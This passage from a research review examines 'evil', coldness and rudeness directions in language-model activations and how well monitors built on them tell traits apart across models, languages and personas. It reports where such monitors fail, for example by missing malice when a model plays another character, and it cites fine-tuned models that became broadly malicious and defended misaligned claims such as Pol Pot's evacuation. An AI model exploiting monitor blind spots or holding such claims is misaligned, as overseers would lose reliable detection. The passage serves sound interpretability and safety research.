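Other traits can also be mistaken for each other, such as coldness for cruelty or warmth for flattery. To find out whether a model distinguishes such traits, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, built directions for 1,036 pairs of opposite traits, including compassion and cruelty. For each pair of traits, language models wrote 1,000 pairs of stories. The two stories in each pair had the same characters and situation but showed opposite traits, a much closer match than the persona-vector recipe provides.

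In Qwen3-8B, the warmth–coldness direction has a cosine of 0.943 with empathy–indifference and 0.850 with care–harm, compared with a median of 0.163 with all the other directions. Scherbakov and colleagues checked whether such close directions are separate by splitting each pair's stories in half and computing the direction from each half. The two results typically had a cosine of about 0.994, an angle of 6 degrees, whereas warmth–coldness and care–harm are 32 degrees apart. For every concept in the three models they examined, the distance to the nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the estimated error in the direction.

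The model therefore has different directions for coldness and harm, but a monitor may still be unable to tell a cold text from a harmful one. Suppose a text is only cold, so its activation lies exactly along the coldness direction with a length of 10. Its coldness score is 10, and its harm score is 10 × 0.85, or 8.5. A harmful text of the same strength would have a harm score of 10. A harm threshold of 8 would flag both texts, so the deportation official's memo could trigger a "cruelty" alarm just because its prose is cold.

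Subtracting the overlap would help. If **c** and **h** are the coldness and harm directions, both scaled to length 1, then **h** − 0.85**c** is perpendicular to **c**, and the cold text scores zero on it. But the new vector's length is only √(1 − 0.85²), or 0.53. After rescaling it to length 1, the harmful text's score on it is 5.3, down from 10. Removing coldness therefore cuts the signal by about half but probably doesn't reduce the noise. Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a large score may come from a neighbouring direction.

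Much of the overlap between the directions seems to be a general sense of good and bad. The main axis they share runs from bad conduct to good conduct and accounts for about 23% to 25% of their total squared length, depending on the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the direction for earning trust rather than breaking it has a cosine of 0.90 with this axis. The square of that cosine is 0.81, so general goodness accounts for 81% of the direction's squared length, leaving 19% for anything specific to trust. This looks like the halo effect in human ratings, and it would make an "evil" direction respond to nearly any kind of bad behaviour.

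The axis only partly matches the difference between praise and complaint, though. Scherbakov and colleagues computed another direction from five-star and one-star product reviews, and its cosine with the average of all their concept directions, which nearly coincides with the axis, was only about 0.3. An angry product review should therefore get a slightly raised score for evil, but not a high one.

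A direction could also separate the stories by their vocabulary alone. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases distinguished the two sides of a typical pair of English stories 98.6% of the time, about as well as the activation directions did on stories they hadn't seen. Success on such stories is therefore weak evidence that a direction has found the concept. A better test replaced the 60 most telling words in the stories with neutral ones like "thing" and "place", then recomputed the direction. In eight of ten cases, the new direction had a cosine of at least 0.94 with the old one. Moral opposites were also among the hardest pairs for the word-counting classifier, whose accuracy was only 72% for egoism and altruism and 83% for truthfulness and lying. A direction that separates these pairs well is probably using more than vocabulary.

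A direction's score can still rise where its label doesn't seem to apply. Scherbakov and colleagues tracked their directions while Qwen3-8B worked on impossible programming tasks. The "sycophancy" score rose whenever the model ran its tests, when there was nobody to flatter, and fell when it went back to writing code. Perhaps the direction also responds to seeking approval, or to hoping for a particular answer, since the "confirmation bias" score rose and fell with it. The scores were relative to the model's average during the task, so a rise doesn't mean the absolute level was high. But anyone who saw only the label would have described the model's behaviour wrongly.

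### A Campbell–Fiske table for evil and rudeness

Campbell and Fiske's method puts these comparisons into a single table. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applied it to language models that play a particular person. The study measured six personality traits by questionnaire, by multiple-choice scenarios and by open-ended answers. Scores for the same trait from different methods agreed more closely than scores for different traits in 63% to 75% of the comparisons, depending on the dataset. That is better than chance, but a quarter or more of the comparisons failed. The study used the models' answers rather than their activations, so its figures don't directly measure how well trait directions separate one trait from another.

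The table needs both evil and rudeness in at least two formats each. The evil directions that Moskvoretskii and colleagues built from descriptions and dialogues can fill some of the cells. A question mark means that the studies named so far give no figure, although someone else may have measured it.

| | Evil, descriptions | Rudeness, descriptions | Evil, dialogues | Rudeness, dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
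| Evil, descriptions | 0.99 | | | |
| Rudeness, descriptions | ? | ? | | |
| Evil, dialogues | 0.47 | ? | 0.93 | |
| Rudeness, dialogues | ? | ? | ? | ? |

The figures of 0.99 and 0.93, which come from changing the judge, measure reliability, while 0.47 measures convergent validity. The figures that would compare evil with rudeness are missing.

The most important missing measurement is the cosine between the evil and rudeness directions within a single format, which has to be below 0.47 for the evil direction to pass. The indirect evidence is mixed, since the two directions developed in parallel during pretraining but responded very differently to fine-tuning. Anyone who already has the vectors could easily compute the missing cosines.

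The data from Scherbakov and colleagues allow a rough version of the same comparison for warmth. They used two language models to write their stories, and directions from one writer's stories had a median cosine of 0.87 with directions from the other's, again in Qwen3-8B. If warmth–coldness is typical in this respect, it narrowly passes against care–harm, where the cosine is 0.85, just below 0.87. It fails against empathy–indifference, where the cosine is 0.943, but that failure matters little because empathy and warmth are nearly synonyms. The narrow pass against care–harm matters more, because a monitor for cruelty most needs to detect the difference between coldness and harm, and that difference is hardly larger than the one between the two writers.

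Cosines are convenient for filling the table, but correlations between scores would be more relevant because a monitor uses scores. The two can differ a lot. A direction that measures only malice and one that measures only rudeness could have a cosine of zero, yet their scores would correlate perfectly if every text in the test set were as rude as it was malicious. The test would then fail to show that either was the wrong measure. So the test set has to include polite threats and helpful replies that contain swearing. A model fine-tuned on good advice full of profanity would be one source of such replies, because it would be rude without a prompt telling it to be hostile.

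## Whether other models, languages and personas give the same direction

If a language model has learned an idea of evil that many writers share, other models trained on similar text should have learned it too. The same model should also keep that idea when it switches to Spanish or takes on a pirate persona. Checking whether different models share the idea is difficult because researchers can't directly compare their directions.

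### What researchers can compare

Cosine similarity multiplies two lists number by number, so it needs lists of equal length whose entries correspond. Qwen 2.5-7B has 3,584 activations per token and Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096, so for these two the calculation can't even start. Equal lengths wouldn't help, because each model arrives at its own arrangement of activations during training. Suppose one tiny model keeps malice in its first activation and hostile tone in its second, and another model does the reverse. Their malice directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a cosine of 0, while the first model's malice direction has a cosine of 1 with the second model's tone direction. (Checkpoints of a single model are an exception, since each one continues from the last.)

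To get around the problem, researchers compute the cosine between every pair of trait directions within each model and check whether the two models' tables of cosines match. They can also run the same neutral texts through both models, fit a map that predicts one model's activations from the other's, and apply the map to a direction. Or they can score the same texts in each model with that model's own direction and correlate the scores.

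Each of these methods can fail to distinguish malice from tone. Two tables can match even if one model's directions follow malice and the other's follow tone. A map that carries malice across will also carry tone, and scores will agree on any set of texts in which the malicious ones are also the rude ones.

Agreement also does little to show whether the direction measures a shared concept of evil or a shared cliché about villains. It is stronger evidence against the view that the prompts determine the direction, but only if the models didn't all work from the same texts.

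### Three models reading the same stories

Scherbakov and colleagues compared their 1,036 directions across Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, they ranked the other 1,035 by cosine similarity and compared the rankings between pairs of models. The median rank correlation was 0.987, and nine in ten concepts had correlations above about 0.967. Dispositions such as active listening had the highest, at over 0.994. The least reproducible concepts were procedural, such as finding an exact closed-form solution (0.868).

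The main axes matched too. The first six appeared in the same order in all three models, and the concepts' positions along them correlated at 0.93 to 0.99. The first is the general axis of good and bad conduct. The fourth runs from avoiding influence to seeking it, and in all three models retaliatory threats lie toward the influence-seeking end.

These models agree with one another far better than Qwen's map agreed with people's in the study by Geng and colleagues (0.765), though the gap means little because the two figures come from different traits and different statistics. Models could still agree closely on a picture of character that people only partly share.

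A bigger problem is that all three models processed the same two million stories, written by two other language models. If the cruel characters in those stories tend to sneer, each model's map will capture sneering along with cruelty. Scherbakov and colleagues themselves suggest that the shared structure reflects the contrasts in the stories. A useful control would be a fourth map made only from the stories' word counts. If it matched the others nearly as well, the 0.987 would reflect the stories more than the models. It might well match, since word counts alone could tell apart the two sides of most story pairs.

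The match is also much weaker when each direction is translated back into words. The researchers listed the 20 words that each direction most encourages a model to produce. For each pair of models, they then divided the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across the two lists, which gave an average of 0.028. Two lists with one word in common score 1/39, or 0.026, so the models typically shared about one word. That is well above chance (0.001), and readings of this kind are noisy. Still, concepts with more reproducible neighbours did not have more words in common, so reproducible neighbours don't guarantee that a direction has the same content in each model.

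### Models that write their own parts

Lu and colleagues gave Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B the same role prompts and questions, but each model wrote its own answers. This is a harder test, and the models agreed on less.

The first axis was nearly the same in every model, and the roles' positions along it correlated above 0.92 for every pair. Bards, ghosts and leviathans were at one end, and reviewers and consultants were at the other. Lu and colleagues interpret this axis as distance from the usual assistant character. On the second axis, Qwen and Llama still correlated at 0.89, but Gemma's correlation with them was below 0.61. On the third, Qwen and Llama correlated at only 0.56, and Gemma's axis was nearly perpendicular to both.

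Qwen's third axis comes closest to a moral contrast, with caregivers and healers at one end and spies, saboteurs and smugglers at the other, although robots are also at the saboteurs' end. Gemma's third axis instead separates solitary scholars from teachers. The models may differ partly because an axis that ranks third in one could rank fifth in another. But nothing here suggests that these models distinguish characters mainly by good and evil.

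Lu and colleagues also fed the finished Gemma model's answers to its base model, and the two models' axes were almost identical. We would expect some agreement anyway, because the finished model was trained from the base model. The result still fits the suspicion that models look more alike when they process the same text.

When Lu and colleagues repeated the work with 240 traits, the first axis ran from conscientious, methodical and calm to flippant, mercurial and bitter. The first axis was competence for Geng and colleagues, good conduct for Scherbakov and colleagues, and likeness to an assistant for Lu and colleagues, even though all three studies included a Qwen model. The choice of traits and texts seems to affect the first axis at least as much as the choice of model does.

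*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* reaches a similar conclusion from three sets of traits in three model families. Directions for the Big Five and for the Myers–Briggs types were almost perpendicular to one another, with 97% to 99% of the maximum effective rank (a measure of how many independent dimensions a set of vectors spans). An ad hoc collection of traits reached only 85%, and the set of traits affected these results more than the model did.

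The set of traits can't be the whole explanation, though. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim found substantial overlap among Big Five directions in LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-8B (*Do Personality Traits Interfere?*). The texts used for each trait presumably matter too. If "evil" and "impolite" were close in every model, the researchers' definitions and prompts could be the reason.

Different models can also share a questionable association. *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (2025) examined several pretrained models and found overlapping activations for moral nihilism and utilitarianism. Moral nihilists think nothing is right or wrong, while utilitarians think we are obliged to do whatever produces the most wellbeing. Perhaps the two sound alike because both dismiss ordinary moral rules. Few philosophers would group them for that reason, even if many models did.

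*Persona corruption and role miscasting* plotted directions for many roles in several models and made one consistent finding about evil itself, that the evil role always lay opposite the default assistant. The plots use only the few axes along which roles vary most, which account for about 40% to 85% of the variation, depending on the model. Two directions can look opposed on those axes and still be largely unrelated in the full space. Poets, pirates and comedians are also among the roles least like Qwen's assistant, so distance from the assistant is weak evidence of evil.

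### Carrying a direction from one model to another

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that separately trained models converge on a common representation of the world as they become more capable. If they are right, a fairly simple map should be enough to transfer a direction from one model to another. In 2025, Alan Chen and colleagues used such maps to transfer probes and steering vectors between different sizes of the same model family, and other teams transferred steering vectors between families.

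Sadeghi and Becker asked whether detection or steering transfers better between models. A steering direction and a detection probe have to be converted differently. Suppose that model B's first activation is always twice model A's, and that their second activations are equal. Steering A with (1, 1) then corresponds to steering B with (2, 1), because the same push is twice as large in B's first activation. But a probe (1, 1) in A adds the two activations, so the equivalent probe in B has to halve the first one, which gives (0.5, 1). A text with activations (3, 4) in A has activations (6, 4) in B, and both probes score it 7.

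Maps between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B were fitted on 12,800 neutral texts, without labels for the concepts later carried across. For truthfulness and sentiment, a probe carried from one model to another kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. For example, if the target's own probe ranks a text with the concept above one without it 97% of the time, the carried probe does so about 88% to 93% of the time.

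Steering directions transferred less well than probes. They kept 44% to 93% of their effect, which was a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of 12 comparisons. This gap may be exaggerated, because the target model's own probes were so close to perfect that the percentages make the transferred probes look better than they were. On a scale without a ceiling, the transferred probes kept 65% to 79%. The maps also fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than neutral text, which could account for some of the loss in steering. These results suggest that the models' representations of both concepts overlap enough to be usable, but only partly.

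Findings about truthfulness and sentiment may not hold for evil. Even if an "evil" direction transferred between models, it might represent a villain's manner rather than malice. A better experiment would start with a direction that scores quiet malice above an actor's recital of a villain's lines in one model, then check whether it still does so in another. That would show whether the models share the distinction between malice and its performance.

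### The same trait in another character

The standard recipe contrasts an evil assistant with a kind one, but a monitor might have to judge a model that is playing another character, such as a doctor or a pirate. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026) repeats the extraction while the model plays different characters, and finds that the direction for a trait such as assertiveness changes with the character. These differences were consistent across traits and personas, and coincided with differences in how well probes worked and how steering changed behaviour.

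Some of the variation between personas could be accurate measurement. An assertive nurse and an assertive drill sergeant behave differently, so the contrast between an assertive and a meek nurse needn't match that between an assertive and a meek sergeant. Evil may vary in the same way, for example between a corrupt judge and a sadistic guard.

A monitor built on the assistant's direction for malice loses accuracy when the model plays a character whose direction differs. If the two directions have a cosine of 0.6, a text with a strength of 10 along the character's direction scores only 6 on the assistant's, which may be below the alarm threshold. According to the paper, probes and steering vectors may degrade as a model moves away from its standard assistant persona, which is when people most need the monitor to work.

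Probes for other quantities transfer better between personas. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues trained probes on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B to predict which of two tasks a model would choose. A probe trained on the assistant's choices also predicted the choices of other personas, including an evil one whose preferences were largely opposite to the assistant's. In Gemma, the probe scored harmful tasks lower than harmless ones when the assistant was active and higher when the evil persona was active. A baseline that only encoded the text did not show this reversal.

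This is good evidence that activations can reflect what the current character wants, not just the words in the text. That is close to what the shared-concept view requires, since malice involves wanting harm. But the probe measures preference in general, and it detects the evil persona only because that persona prefers harmful tasks. An "evil" direction built from the usual difference of means might not pick up the same information. The model was also instructed to adopt the evil persona.

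A character that a model acquires through training may differ from one it is prompted to play. *When role playing do models believe what they say* examined models from three families that had become broadly malicious after narrow fine-tuning. When a user challenged their misaligned claims, the models maintained them about half the time. One repeated that Pol Pot's evacuation of Cambodia's cities was a reasonable logistical decision. The fine-tuning had also shifted how the models represented truth in general. It could presumably shift an evil direction too, in which case a vector extracted before fine-tuning might fit the fine-tuned model poorly.

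### Thirty-one languages

The largest comparison of languages concerns the assistant character. For *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) had a language model translate role prompts and questions into 30 languages, and Qwen3-32B answered in each. For each language, they computed Lu and colleagues' assistant axis, which is the average activation for ordinary answers minus the average for role-play. The axes can be compared by cosine because they all come from one model.

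The cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Noise explains little of this range. Two independent English runs had a cosine of 0.969 with each other, and two Swahili runs had a cosine of 0.886. If the underlying axes were identical, noise of that size would lower the cosine between English and Swahili only to about 0.93, which is √(0.969 × 0.886).

Yoo and colleagues also tried the persona-vector method, contrasting the assistant with five roles very unlike it. The table shows how closely the directions matched their English counterparts. It groups languages by their share of pages in Common Crawl, a large archive of the web.

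| Share of web pages | Languages | Assistant axis | Persona-vector recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1% | 11 | 0.846 | 0.918 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 0.777 | 0.860 |
| Under 0.1% | 9 | 0.577 | 0.713 |

Both methods show the same decline. The persona vectors also became shorter, from an average length of 17.5 in the first group to 8.9 in the last, so the model distinguishes the assistant from other characters less sharply in languages with little text online. It also played the roles less convincingly in those languages, with a judge rating 82% of answers in the first group as fully in character, against 38% in the last. Yoo and colleagues found the same trends for the assistant axis when they kept all the answers, so the filter didn't cause them, but weak role-playing could still contribute.

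Chinese is an exception. It has plenty of text online, and a Chinese company developed Qwen, yet the cosine between the Chinese and English axes was only 0.62. The Chinese axis was also the longest of all 31. One explanation Yoo and colleagues offer is that the model's Chinese assistant is defined partly by following rules, such as those on politically sensitive subjects.

Two directions with a low cosine can still represent the same thing. When Yoo and colleagues analysed which words each axis makes the model more likely to say, the top word was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 of the 31 languages. The differences between axes also had modest practical effects. Steering away from the assistant along a language's own axis raised the rate of harmful answers by only 2.1 percentage points more than steering along the English axis.

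Interpreting scores is riskier. Lu and colleagues proposed a minimum score on the assistant axis, below which a safeguard would push the model back toward its usual character. Yoo and colleagues found that ordinary answers in all 30 other languages fell below the threshold set in English. A monitor using this threshold would flag a normal conversation in Swahili, or even Spanish, as a departure from the assistant.

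None of this measures evil. The closest test is a study by Juann Kim and Minku Kang. Yoo and colleagues cite it as finding that evil persona vectors transfer better from languages with a lot of text to languages with little than in reverse. Successful transfer suggests that the languages share something. The asymmetry could arise because a direction extracted in a language with a lot of text is less noisy, or because the villain the model portrays in a language with little text comes partly from English.

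There is more evidence on moral traits in general. Scherbakov and colleagues generated their stories in English, Mandarin, Russian, Spanish and German. When they left one language out and tested the resulting directions on it, the typical direction still separated the two sides almost perfectly (0.997 to 0.999, where 1 is perfect). Mandarin again differed from the other languages, and because this happened in all three models, Qwen's Chinese origins can't be the only reason. But the part of the direction specific to Mandarin was only 9% to 12% as long as the whole. All five languages have a great deal of text online, and the same two writers produced the stories, so the result may not extend to a language like Swahili or to stories that Mandarin speakers wrote themselves.

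Directions extracted in different languages shouldn't necessarily agree perfectly. The German word *böse* can mean wicked, but it can also describe a naughty child or an angry friend. A direction extracted from German prompts that used this word ought to differ from the English one if it reflects how German speakers use it. Anyone who holds that the direction measures a shared concept would then have to specify which speakers share it. If every language instead gave the same villain stereotype as English, that could be a sign that the stereotype came from English text.

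### Models that refuse the part

Models also differ in whether they will play a villain. Zeng and colleagues found that a safety-trained model refused to write the evil examples, so the extraction method produced no direction. However, a direction extracted from a related fine-tuned model affected the safety-trained model.

The extraction method requires a model to act out the trait, and the safer model didn't, so the missing direction wasn't evidence that it had no representation of evil. The direction borrowed from the related model reflected how that model acted evil, so it would be a mistake to call it the safer model's own idea of evil. The result shows only that the safer model could respond to the borrowed direction.

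Models differ in how they portray evil when prompted, which affects any comparison between them, and refusal is the extreme case. One model may write a convincing schemer, another a shouting caricature, and a third only the few mild answers that its training permits. Their "evil" directions could then differ even if all three had the same concept of evil. Zeng and colleagues found that differences of this kind were common among the 19 general personality and style traits they studied in two models. Steering could bring out 16 of the traits in Qwen3-8B but only 7 in gpt-oss-20b, although they caution that the models also differ in size and family.

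Having models read stories avoids the problem because reading doesn't require them to comply with a request. This is why Scherbakov and colleagues could build the same 1,036 directions in every model. But two models wrote the stories, so a direction computed this way describes how the reading model represents the writing models' idea of evil. When several reading models give similar directions, it may only be because they represent that idea similarly.
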